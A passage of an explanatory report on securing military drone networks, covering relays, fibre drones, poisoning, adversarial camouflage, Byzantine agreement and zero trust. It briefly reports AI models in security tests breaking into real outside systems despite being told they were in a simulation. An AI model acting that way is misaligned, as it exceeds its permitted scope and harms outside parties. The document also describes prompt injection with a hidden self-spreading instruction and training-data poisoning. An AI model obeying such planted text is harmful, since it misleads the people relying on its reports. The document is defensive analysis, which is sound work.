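Relaying messages through drones also lets an intruder do more with a captured one. If only the ground stations relay, a captured drone handles only its own traffic. If drone 7's messages pass through three of the other 19 drones, chosen at random, and one of those 19 has been captured, it will be on the route 16% of the time. Encryption between drone 7 and the command system stops the captured drone from reading or altering the messages, but it can still drop them, delay them or record when they pass. The other drones may also forward whatever the intruder sends, because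 it comes from a node with valid keys. Sending urgent reports over two routes with no relay in common prevents a single captured drone from blocking them by dropping messages, but it uses more airtime and doesn't stop the intruder from using the mesh to reach other nodes.

Relays that all use similar radios can also fail together, so a network needs several different ways to carry messages. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine has moved towards combining several satellite and ground links and treats poor connections as normal. Molloy lists mesh radios, civilian mobile networks, fibre and couriers among the backups. In June 2025, Ukraine controlled attack drones deep inside Russia over Russian mobile networks. According to Molloy, the operation used about 117 drones and destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. Software on each drone kept it stable when the operator's commands arrived late.

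Russia also had to look for alternatives after losing Starlink in February 2026. Its forces were using mesh networks for long-range drones and looking for other options. In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, ISW, a US think tank, judged that the loss was already reducing Russia's ability to hit distant Ukrainian supply lines, but did not expect it to end the campaign.

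### Fibre and onboard autonomy in Ukraine

A fibre-guided drone exchanges commands and video with its operator through a thin glass cable that it unwinds as it flies. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, and the link emits no radio signal for an enemy to locate. Molloy dates the first documented use at the front to March 2024. The usual range was 15–25 kilometres in January 2026, and later reports put it at 40–50 kilometres, or 65 for some Russian drones. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres are now on sale in Russia, but this does not show that a drone can carry one that far with a useful load.

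Ukraine's National Guard now uses fibre for 70% of its drones, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the effect of fibre when they say it made the jamming contest obsolete. The head of Kvertus says fibre drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025. His company has an interest in saying so, but fibre does have drawbacks. The reel makes a drone heavier and slower, and the cable snags on trees. Soldiers told Molloy that they shoot slow fibre drones down with shotguns. Quality is also uneven. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a soldier whose unit took risks to haul faulty drones out and fetch working ones. Fibre suits a single attack better than a network of 20 drones that need to share what they see.

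Onboard software can take over when a radio link fails near the target. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even simple aiming software raised hit rates compared with manual control, but give no percentages. In August 2026 an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment described partly autonomous drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the operator (24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026)). His unit uses these drones, and accounts like his establish that the method works, but not how often it fails or hits the wrong target.

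Many systems, including interceptor drones, still depend on a communications link. One of Molloy's interviewees, who works with interceptors, says manufacturers are trying to make them fully autonomous but "are not there yet". The Starshield limits therefore hit interceptors hard, just as the threat was growing. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Zelenskyy said SpaceX denied that any restrictions were in place.

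### Working without contact

Even the best combination of links will sometimes fail. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes US analysts who urged commanders to plan for such failures. Soldiers in the July 2026 NGC2 trial lost connections without any publicly known attack. A node therefore needs to receive instructions before it loses contact.

Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout builds AI software for such conditions, describes one approach in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. The node keeps running the last approved AI model and stores its detections until a link returns. It doesn't retrain the model in flight, because nobody could test the result. The node's orders set out in advance whether to continue a limited task, return, hold position or land. Drone 7's orders might be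 to search one valley until 14:00, stay inside a marked area and come home when the battery reaches 30%. Hellander says his company's software ran without a connection at −18°C in a demonstration. That shows the computing can work in the cold, but not how well the model performs against an enemy.

Storing reports takes little memory, but sending an hour of stored 2 Mbit/s video over a 20 kbit/s link would take 100 hours. The drone should send its reports first and deliver the video after it lands.

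Stored reports also conflict with the freshness rule, because a command system that discards everything older than 400 milliseconds would reject all of them. The system needs a separate category for late reports. It can add these to the record, but they cannot trigger a strike without a new sighting, because a truck that was driving at 40 km/h half an hour ago could now be 20 kilometres away.

When drone 7 regains contact, the order of the steps matters:

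1. The drone and the ground station authenticate each other, and the station checks that nobody has revoked drone 7.
2. The drone corrects its clock and collects new keys and the current list of revoked nodes.
3. It collects new orders and drops any that a commander has cancelled.
4. The two sides compare the last message number they hold from each node. If drone 7 has drone 12's messages up to 340 and the station has them up to 355, the station sends only 341 to 355.
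5. The command system merges the reports and marks anything that drone 7 accepted from a node after its revocation.

Software can use message numbers to remove exact duplicates, but not to tell whether drones 7 and 12 saw the same tank. For that, it has to compare the times and places of the sightings, and a person may have to settle doubtful cases. Always keeping the newest entry is simple but dangerous, because a node whose clock runs an hour fast would overwrite everyone else's reports.

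### How long old permissions should last

A disconnected drone can check signatures, message numbers and expiry dates, and whether its own software matches the approved version. It cannot find out whether someone has since captured a neighbour, cancelled an order or withdrawn a faulty model. It has to act on old permissions, and a single time limit for all of them works badly. The limit should depend on how much harm an enemy could do with each one. The times below are illustrative:

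| What the node may do | How long after last contact |
|---|---|
| Navigate and fly home | No limit |
| Record and store video | The whole mission |
| Relay other nodes' encrypted traffic | Up to a day |
| Send target reports that others treat as trusted | A few hours |
| Carry out an earlier attack order, if armed | Minutes, as set in the order |
| Admit new nodes or accept remote software updates | Not at all |

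Like the timers that erase keys, these limits should outlast most periods of jamming. But a permission too dangerous to leave open that long should expire sooner, even though the unit then loses some capability whenever it is out of contact. An enemy who has taken a drone apart can ignore limits in its software, so the other nodes must also enforce them by checking the expiry dates on the drone's credentials.

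Expiry dates work only if the drone's clock is right. A spoofed satellite signal that sets the clock back by a day would make yesterday's permissions valid again, and one that sets it forward could make today's expire early. A clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses less than three seconds in a month. A drone with such a clock can therefore safely ignore any satellite signal that would move it by more than a few seconds.

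## Which weaknesses of AI does encryption leave open?

A valid signature proves who sent a report, but not that the report is true. An enemy who cannot forge a drone's messages can still mislead the drone, which will then encrypt, sign and send a false report. AI gives the enemy more ways to do this, because a model's output depends on its training data and updates as well as on camera images, and some models also act on text written by other models.

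### Patterns that fool the camera

A recognition model gives a picture a score for each type of object, and reports a tank if the tank score passes a threshold. The model doesn't process shapes as a person does, so an enemy can use a painted pattern to push the score below the threshold without needing a key or radio. A soldier watching the same video would still see a tank.

A pattern that works in a digital image can fail on a real vehicle, because it has to keep working after it is printed, placed and photographed again, as *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a test of a 1:18 scale model vehicle wrapped in patterned matte film. Across various angles, distances and conditions, the film fooled three families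 of recognition model 66%, 73% and 71% of the time. It fooled them more often in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones. A muddy, full-sized vehicle seen from a moving drone would differ even more from the simulation.

The enemy may not need to know which model the drones use. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its vehicle patterns also worked against detectors other than those used to design them, and in the physical world. But the method edits flat pictures and does not model a vehicle's shape, its materials or a change of viewpoint. *VFACamou* (2026) applies the idea to soldiers' clothing and tries to fool human observers as well as software. If that works in the field, having a person check the video will help less.

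### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. For example, an enemy could try to make a model miss every truck that carries a certain mark while still recognising all other trucks. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the problem, because none of the test pictures would contain the mark.

In May 2025, US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended it to defence companies and owners of national security systems. The guidance reports research from 2023 on how cheaply someone could poison public datasets. Some of these datasets are only lists of web addresses of pictures. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can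 buy it and replace the pictures. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. Wikipedia is also vulnerable because it publishes copies of its text at known times. Someone who edited pages just before a copy was made could get false text into as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia before editors corrected it.

An army may train its tank recogniser on its own pictures, but the army often starts from a general model that someone else trained on public data. Models that defend military networks are more directly exposed to public data. *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) reviewed 52 articles and found that the datasets used for such models included social media posts and files from VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. It does not report that anyone poisoned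 these sources.

Cryptography helps with part of this problem. The guidance recommends that dataset compilers publish a hash of each item, so that users can discard any picture that has changed since. It also recommends signing the original data and every revision with quantum-resistant signatures. Even a long ML-DSA-87 signature adds less than a thousandth of one per cent to the size of a 500-megabyte dataset or model. But a signature can only verify that data has not changed since it was signed, so it cannot reveal poisoning that happened earlier. Similarly, the guidance notes that signed records of a picture's origin do not show whether its content is "true".

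The remaining defences deal with the data itself. Engineers can remove statistical oddities, compare several separately trained models, or accept a picture's caption only if it appears on many unrelated websites. If only a little of the data is poisoned, adding clean data also dilutes the poison. NSA suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the world, and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient enemy could poison the data slowly. Retraining drones' models in the field within hours, as planned under the Pentagon contract described earlier, would leave less time for any of these checks.

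### Corrupted updates from trusted drones

In federated learning, raw video stays on the drones, and a server averages their changes to the model into a new version for all of them. NSA presents this as a privacy technique, but it also lets any one drone alter the model the others run.

Suppose that 19 drones report that a number in the model should rise by 0.1. The enemy controls a twentieth drone, which reports that it should fall by 10. The average is (19 × 0.1 − 10) ÷ 20, or about −0.4, so the single false report lowers the number when it should have risen. If the server takes the middle value instead of the average, the result is 0.1 and the false report has no effect. Engineers call methods like this robust averaging. They take little computing time and withstand false reports as long as the enemy controls fewer than half of the drones.

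A careful enemy can still shift the middle value by sending plausible updates. Suppose honest updates range evenly from 0.05 to 0.15, and seven of the 20 drones are captured and all report 0.05. Each report is within the normal range, but the middle value falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. Over many rounds, this bias could add up. Using the middle value also discards useful disagreement. If only three of the 20 drones have flown over snow, the server will treat what they learned as an error.

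Confidentiality and integrity also conflict in decentralised training. NSA recommends using secure multi-party computation, which lets machines calculate a joint result without revealing what each contributed. However, a server that receives only the total cannot pick out a false update. The machines could do the robust averaging inside the protected calculation, but that takes much more computing and communication, and drones are short of both. Signed updates at least let a unit identify a captured drone's past contributions and rebuild the model without them.

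### A false report with a valid signature

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment on false data with valid signatures. The experiment was entirely simulated, and the task was collecting data, not finding targets. Three drones served 20 ground sensors, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, chose every five seconds which sensors they should visit. The model could not observe the sensors directly, so it relied on a report of each one's stored data, remaining battery and radio signal loss.

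The attacker changed these numbers, by up to a factor of three, so that unimportant sensors looked urgent and urgent ones did not. In one version the attacker altered reports on their way to the language model. In another, the attacker controlled the software that wrote the reports and could sign them. The researchers ran each case 30 times and counted lost data packets.

| Attack | Response | Average packets lost |
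|---|---|---|
| None | No defence | 40 |
| None | All five checks | 41 |
| Reports altered in transit | No defence | 125 |
| Reports altered in transit | Signature check, then reuse the last accepted report | 224 |
| Reports altered in transit | Signature check, then switch to a simple scheduler | 89 |
| False reports with valid signatures | Signature check | 126 |
| False reports with valid signatures | Signature and consistency checks, then reuse the last accepted report | 220 |
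| False reports with valid signatures | Signature and consistency checks, then switch to a simple scheduler | 90 |

The signature check was no better than having no defence when false reports carried valid signatures. A consistency check used the known positions of the drones and sensors to predict how much each signal should weaken, and rejected reports that differed too much from the prediction. It caught every report in which the attacker had distorted the signal values by about 3% or more.

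Detecting the false reports nevertheless made the mission go worse. Each time the system rejected a report, it reused the last one it had accepted. Under a constant attack that report never changed, so the drones kept acting on old information while other sensors filled up and lost data. Losses were 79% higher than with no defence when the attacker altered reports in transit, and 74% higher when the false reports had valid signatures. Designers of a military network therefore have to decide what the command system should do after it rejects a false target report, as well as how it detects one.

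Switching to a simple scheduler that ignored the suspect reports cut the losses to about 90 packets. But that scheduler was then in use about 93% of the time, so the attacker had effectively switched off the AI. Used alone, a rule that no sensor should go too long without a visit removed 37.5% of the extra losses, although it detected no attacks.

The full set of checks increased losses by only 2.7% when nobody was attacking and added only about 0.13 milliseconds to each five-second cycle. However, the simulated area was only 100 metres square. Signal strength varies more in a larger area, so more false values would look plausible. Homaei and colleagues also tested only one way of replacing a rejected report, which was to reuse old values. Estimating the missing values from the drones' positions might work better.

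### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The attacker described by Homaei and colleagues altered numbers, but an attacker can also hide instructions in text that a language model processes, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. The risk is greater when the model is part of an agent, a program that can use tools and take actions, and greater still when agents pass work to one another.

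Suppose one agent translates captured documents, another plans drone searches from the translations, and a third drafts orders. The enemy leaves behind a document with a hidden line instructing any software that reads it to describe the eastern road as clear. If the translating agent follows the instruction, the planning agent receives a report with a trusted agent's valid signature and no record that the claim came from the enemy. If the hidden line also instructs software to repeat the line in its output, the instruction can spread from agent to agent like the malware described earlier.

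The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns about this kind of trust between agents. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, because the agent has broad permissions and other agents trust what it does. The logs look normal because a genuine agent carried out every action.

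Several of the agencies' recommendations are cryptographic. Each agent should have its own keys, commands should be signed, and an agent should prove its identity again before every sensitive action and prove that it is running unmodified code. These measures keep impostors out but don't stop prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction still has its own keys and unmodified code.

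Limits on what an agent may do are more useful here. The guidance recommends giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs and making it consider how trustworthy each source is. It also recommends that several agents approve any moderate-stakes action, and that a person also approve any high-stakes one. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Approval by several agents is probably the weakest of these measures if they all run the same model and read the same document. The agencies also recommend filters for hidden instructions, but say that controls on inputs only "partially mitigate" the common risks. The guidance uses invented scenarios to illustrate its advice and does not measure how well any of these defences work.

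The bluntest advice in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit that remained after an update in September. NSA (2026) encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt the guidance, but an agent that drafted orders for armed drones would exceed that limit. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that Britain's cyber agency had separately urged tight access controls, human oversight and sandboxing (running agents in a closed-off environment). Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that by October US agencies were also recommending ten voluntary practices for responding when an agent goes wrong.

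### What a captured model gives away

An enemy who captures a drone may be able to copy its AI model, because the processor has to decrypt the model to run it. Even if a secure chip keeps the model hidden, the enemy can show a working drone thousands of pictures, record its answers and train an imitation. The NSA also warns that an attacker can sometimes infer details of a model's training data from its answers, which for a military model might include pictures from secret reconnaissance.

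An enemy with a copy of an AI model can test attacks on it before using them. Homaei and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving one attacker an exact copy of the scheduler's model. For each decision, the attacker tried eight possible false reports on the copy and sent the most harmful one. This took 6,960 queries and 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. With all the defences running, average losses were 43 packets with this attacker and 41 with a similar attacker that lacked the model. That difference is small enough to be chance. But in two of the 30 runs, the attacker with the model caused 47 and 57 additional lost packets, more than doubling the normal losses.

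The stolen model helped so little on average because the other checks allowed only small distortions. No such limit applies to what an enemy can put in front of a camera, so a copied recognition model would probably help an enemy more than a copied scheduler. A stolen model is also harder to replace than a stolen key, because a unit can generate a new key in minutes, while a new model takes time to train and may keep some of the old one's blind spots.

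### Agreement when some nodes lie

Some decisions need the whole network to agree, such as which drones to exclude or which version of the map is current. A captured node can prevent agreement by sending conflicting information to different nodes. Computer scientists call a node that may behave in any way, including sending such conflicting information, a Byzantine node. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and two colleagues about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

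Without signatures, three nodes cannot reliably agree if one of them is Byzantine, meaning that it may send false or conflicting messages. Suppose the command system orders drone 7 to search the north valley, and drone 12 then reports that its own order was to search the south. Either the command system sent conflicting orders or drone 12 is misreporting its order. Drone 7 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot know which order to follow. In general, agreement without signatures requires that fewer than a third of the nodes be Byzantine, so a network of 24 can tolerate seven but not eight.

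Signatures remove this ambiguity. Drone 12 cannot forge an order from the command system, so if it produces a signed order to search the south, the command system must have signed both orders. The honest drones can then all fall back on an agreed default, such as holding position. If messages always arrive within a known time, signed orders let the honest nodes reach agreement no matter how many others lie. If each node starts with its own observation, and the network has to adopt whatever the honest nodes agree on, the honest nodes must be in the majority, so a network of 24 could tolerate up to 11 dishonest ones.

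This protection takes time, because liars can hold back a conflicting order until the last moment. To tolerate seven liars, the nodes pass orders on for eight rounds, each adding its signature. Any order with eight signatures has passed through at least one honest node, which has already sent it to everyone else. With ML-DSA-87, eight signatures total about 37 kilobytes, which would take 31 seconds to send over the 9.6 kilobit-per-second radio link in the earlier example.

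Jamming breaks the assumption that messages arrive within a known time, so the one-third limit applies again, even with signatures. If seven of the 24 nodes may be dishonest, a node can't wait for more than 17 votes, because the dishonest nodes may never answer. Any two groups of 17 share at least 10 members (17 + 17 − 24), and at least three of those are honest. Honest nodes vote only once, so two groups cannot approve conflicting decisions. If eight nodes may be dishonest, a node can wait for only 16 votes. Two groups of 16 might share only eight members, and all eight could be dishonest nodes that signed both decisions. The contradictory signatures would eventually expose them, but perhaps only after half the drones had acted.

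Requiring 17 votes also lets a jammer block decisions. If it silences eight honest drones, only 16 nodes can vote and the network can't decide anything until contact returns. Voting uses radio capacity as well. If every node sends its vote separately to every other, one round takes 552 messages, though 24 broadcasts are enough when all the nodes can hear one another. Target reports arrive too often for the nodes to vote on each one, but voting suits rare decisions such as removing a node.

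Tolerating seven compromised nodes out of 24 gives less protection than it seems to. If the enemy had a 5% chance of controlling each node, independently of the others, it would control more than seven only about once in 70,000 cases. But a single flaw in shared software could give it all 24. The limit also assumes that each vote comes from a real, properly registered machine. An agent reportedly added more than 1,000 Russian terminals to Ukraine's Starlink list, which would be enough to win almost any vote if they were voting nodes.

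### When every honest sensor is wrong

Agreement methods make honest nodes reach the same answer, but that answer can be false. If the enemy puts a convincing inflatable tank in a field, all 20 drones may be honest and still vote unanimously that the tank is real.

Voting can make detection worse. Suppose a camouflage pattern makes each drone miss a vehicle 70% of the time, roughly as often as the film on the scale model succeeded, and that three drones fail independently. A majority of them will miss the vehicle 78% of the time, so a single drone would do better. If one sighting is enough to raise an alert, the three miss the vehicle only 34% of the time, but the network is easier to fool with decoys. Drones that run the same model and view the same paint will often fail together, so extra drones help less than the 34% figure suggests.

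Using different kinds of sensor makes deception harder than using extra copies of one. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a system that combines radar, radio, sound and images. Each observation carries its source, a confidence score and an expiry time, and the system forms a mission only when the required observations fall close enough together in time and a supervisor has authorised it. A painted pattern that fools a camera doesn't change a vehicle's engine noise, so the enemy would have to deceive several sensors at once. However, a real target detected by only one sensor has to wait. The paper illustrates the proposal with a coastal case but reports no field results, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

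Drones can also check one another's positions. If satellite navigation puts two drones 100 metres apart but their radios measure 160 metres, at least one position is wrong, and measurements from other neighbours can show which. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, built a defence on this principle and simulated it with 500 drones. Again, the method would fail if the enemy could shift every drone's position by the same distance in the same direction, because the distances between them would still look right.

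### Trust scores

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, 20% of the drones are insiders that might report false positions. To find them, a manager mixes small test tasks, such as flying quickly to a given point, with the real ones. It adjusts its trust in each drone based on how promptly and accurately the drone performs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each drone has a 20% chance of being an insider, and that honest drones pass a test 95% of the time and insiders 60%. A single failure raises the chance that a drone is an insider to 67%, since insiders who fail (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08) outnumber honest drones that fail (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04) by two to one. Ten straight passes from the start lower it from 20% to below 1%. But a patient enemy could make a captured drone behave perfectly until a critical moment. Wang and colleagues therefore give good behaviour less weight as it ages, penalise betrayal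 heavily and include ratings from neighbouring drones.

During the simulated attack, this defence did better than three alternatives, including one that kept all the drones cooperating at full strength throughout, on a measure that combines communication delay, energy use and the risk of position errors. Wang and colleagues do not report how many insiders were caught or how many honest drones were wrongly excluded, and those figures matter more to a commander. In real use, the test tasks would also drain the drones' batteries. Jamming could delay honest drones, so an enemy might be able to lower their scores without capturing any of them. It is therefore better to check a low-scoring drone again than to exclude it automatically.

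### Limits built into hardware

When every check on data has failed, a drone's hardware can still block some physical actions. Borghoff and colleagues place a board of analogue circuits between the flight computer and the motors. The circuits can limit thrust, intervene if the drone tilts too far, or hold it back from an obstacle. They work in parallel, so any one of them can override the computer. They don't run software, so an enemy who takes over the drone's software by radio can't rewrite them.

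These circuits restrict how a drone moves but can't detect a wrong target, so a drone flying smoothly towards the wrong truck would pass every check. One of the proposed circuits also lands or stops the drone when a radio guard tone disappears, so a jammer might ground a whole swarm. A military version would need to distinguish a lost signal from a stop command, perhaps by letting the drone fly home first.

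*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes extending hardware enforcement to a mission's rules. A programmable chip would reject outdated observations and block sensitive steps until a person approved them, whatever the AI recommended. The researchers have not built a complete prototype or measured its performance. Because the chip is programmable, an army would also have to protect the channel through which the chip receives new rules.

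## How can one breach be kept from spreading?

An army with hundreds of devices should expect the enemy to take over at least one of them, so it has to limit what the enemy can do next. Zero trust does this by checking every request, and segmentation by dividing the network so that most machines cannot contact one another.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an artillery officer uses a tablet to ask the command system for new target reports from the north valley. On an older network, the officer would log in once in the morning and could then open almost anything. Under zero trust, the request goes through these steps:

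1. The officer inserts a smart card and enters a PIN. An identity service confirms the officer's name, unit and role.
2. The tablet proves its own identity with the private key in its secure chip. A stolen card therefore won't work on the enemy's own computer.
3. The tablet reports its state, including its software version and the result of its last malware scan.
4. A decision program reads the label on the data: secret, target report, north valley.
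5. The program applies a rule. In this case, artillery officers may read target reports from their own sector on a tablet updated within the past 30 days.
6. The program issues a signed permission to read those reports for 15 minutes.
7. A second program, which controls access to the data, delivers the reports. It records the request, the decision and the reasons on a separate machine, where an intruder on the tablet cannot delete them.

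The system can grant partial access. If the tablet was last updated 40 days ago, for example, the officer might still be able to read reports but not send a fire mission.

Suppose the unit divides the 20 drones among four sectors, and the enemy seizes the tablet at a random moment while the officer is logged in. With an eight-hour login and no limits by sector, the enemy could read new reports from all 20 drones for another four hours on average. Under the rules above, it could read reports from five drones for seven and a half minutes. The exposure falls from 4,800 drone-minutes to 37.5, a factor of 128.

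That calculation excludes reports already stored on the tablet and applies only if the officer knows the tablet is gone. If the enemy infects a tablet secretly, as Russia tried to do in Ukraine, the malware gets a new permission each time the officer renews the login. The check on the tablet's state might catch the malware, but only if it cannot falsify the result.

### Dividing the example network

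In the 24-node network, the unit could let each drone open connections only to the two ground stations, the ground stations only to the drones and the server, and the command system only to the server. A captured drone could then contact two machines instead of 23. With the 3% chance of infection per contact used earlier, it would infect 0.06 other machines on average, compared with 0.7 on a flat network.

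A ground station still has to contact 21 machines, so an infected station would infect 0.63 others on average. The unit should therefore apply its strictest checks to the ground stations. The stations can relay encrypted messages without being allowed to log in to the server or change the drones' software.

Drones can still forward one another's messages in a mesh, because these rules limit only which machines may open a connection. But the rules don't protect the software that first processes a radio signal. An attack on that software, like the ones that disrupted missions in Pentagon tests, could take over a neighbouring drone before any rule applied.

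A unit also has to verify that its network segments are isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration left AI models connected to the internet during security tests. The models broke into real outside systems, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation. A unit can check its segments by putting a test machine in each one and regularly using it to try to reach machines that should be out of bounds.

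### The evidence that partial adoption helps

DOT&E reported that in its fiscal 2022 assessments, even partial zero trust could help commands carry out their missions under cyberattack if the defenders were well trained. It had not yet seen a complete version, which would combine repeated identity checks, very small network segments, encryption, protection on each device, automation and thorough logging. Segmentation and limits on each user's access were still weak across the Pentagon.

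DOT&E published no figures comparing commands that had adopted zero trust with those that had not. Early adopters probably also have better defenders, which would exaggerate the benefit in such a comparison. The two headquarters where red teams could not move around even after receiving access show that containment is possible, but other kinds of hardening might have achieved the same result.

Some complete products have also done well in tests. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network, built one called Thunderdome. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* reports that Thunderdome passed 152 zero-trust exercises in April 2025. In *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense*, Arrington (2025) told Congress that Thunderdome and the Navy's Flank Speed had reached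 the Pentagon's advanced level. These tests show that the technology can work, but some bases may still configure it incorrectly.

### Gateways between secret and unclassified networks

Some networks have to stay separate because they hold information at different classification levels. But a secret command system may need video from unclassified drones, so something has to carry data between the networks.

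A one-way gateway, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. It has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, with no hardware that could send a signal back, so nobody can leak secret files back through it. The receiver can't request missing packets, so the sender has to add error correction or send everything more than once. If 1% of packets are lost at random, sending each one twice cuts the loss to 0.01% but doubles the traffic.

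A diode doesn't stop malware from travelling in the permitted direction, so the gateway also needs a filter. For target reports, the filter might accept only vehicle types from a fixed list, coordinates inside the area of operations and times within the past hour. It would then build a new message from those values and discard the original, along with anything hidden in it. Video is much harder to filter because it has no short list of permitted values. Converting it to another format destroys many hidden payloads but may also remove detail that a recognition model needs.

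The filter must decrypt a report to read it, and the new message it produces does not match drone 7's signature. The gateway therefore has to sign the new message itself and should keep the original for investigators. Everyone on the secret network then has to trust the gateway, which makes it an attractive target.

Data leaving the secret network needs a different check, because an intruder could hide secrets in fields that look harmless. If each report's coordinates contain four more digits than anyone needs, those digits can hold about 13 bits, so 20 reports could carry a 256-bit key. The filter can prevent this by rounding the coordinates.

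*DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, wants gateways like these at the boundaries between units. A corps commander could accept the risk of using unchecked data inside the corps, but the data would have to pass through a security device before it reached SIPRNet, the Pentagon's wider secret network. This seems a sensible compromise, because the corps could use a new drone's video at once without exposing other units.

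### Labels on data shared with allies

Allies need some of the same data but rarely all of it. A label can mark a report as secret and list Britain and Australia as countries that may see it. The originator signs the label together with the report, so nobody can change the label unnoticed. The decision program compares the label with each user's country.

Labels become more restrictive when software combines reports, because only countries allowed to see every source may see the result. If Britain and Australia may see one report, and Britain and Canada may see another, only Britain may see a map that uses both. If an ally may see 90% of reports, chosen independently, it could see only about 35% of maps built from ten reports. An AI-generated summary should follow the same rule, because it may repeat a detail from any document the model read. A person can approve a less restrictive version,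 but this takes time.

The Pentagon is rebuilding the network it shares with allies to follow zero-trust principles. Arrington told Congress that this would let the Pentagon add or remove foreign partners as missions required. It could then remove a partner by changing a rule instead of building a new network, but this would not recover anything the partner had already downloaded.

### The Pentagon's timetable

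According to a DoD Inspector General audit, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 directed the Pentagon to extend zero trust to classified networks, weapons and operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment, such as water pumps and power supplies). The Pentagon measures progress by counting capabilities, with a minimum "target" level and a stricter "advanced" one.

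| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Office networks, unclassified and secret | End of fiscal 2027 (91 capabilities) | End of fiscal 2032 (61 more) |
| Operational technology | End of fiscal 2030, provisional (84 capabilities) | End of fiscal 2033, provisional (21 more) |
| Weapon systems | Fiscal 2035 or later, a soft goal | No date |

The capability counts come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). In *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), Resnick, who led the zero-trust office, calls the dates for operational technology "notional". Perez reports in *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* that the Pentagon's guidance on operational technology sets no deadline. Resnick gave the 2035 date for weapons in Breaking Defense's *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems* (2025), but called it a placeholder and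 said zero trust might not make sense for every weapon. In December 2025 the Pentagon was still working on formal dates for weapons.

Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, less than ten months away. In September 2025 Resnick told MeriTalk that the armed services would need "every bit" of the 24 months then left. The identity service is a particular concern. Arrington said that all systems had to connect to an identity provider by the last quarter of fiscal 2026. But *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its next identity service. The Pentagon may formally meet the deadline with its old service and replace it later.

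US civilian agencies have had similar trouble. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that only five of 22 had fully addressed selected federal guidance in their zero-trust plans, and officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things. The audit examined plans, so it doesn't measure how secure the agencies' networks are.

Weapons and operational technology have later dates partly because cutting off a suspicious machine can do as much harm as an attack. Resnick pointed out that shutting down a water or power system to protect it is "a denial of service on yourself". The Pentagon has also been preparing scorecards that tell commanders which weapon components are vulnerable. Breaking Defense's *DoD working on cyber ‘warfighter scorecards’ for COCOMs’ weapons systems* describes a plan for units to practise missions with such a component removed, which would show what a crew loses when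 defenders isolate part of an aircraft or tank. Many of these machines are old, and Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders are now working to secure legacy hardware.

### Delay, lost contact and a new central target

Checking every request takes time. Mitchell reports that the hub that lets users from one armed service reach another's systems causes "severe latency". A better hub could reduce this delay, but a slow radio link would still cause some. A permission signed with ML-DSA-87, the Pentagon's chosen post-quantum signature, takes about four seconds to send over the 9.6 kilobit-per-second link described earlier. Renewing permissions for all 24 nodes every 15 minutes would use about a tenth of the link's capacity, and renewing them every minute would exceed it. A unit with poor radio links therefore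 needs permissions that last longer.

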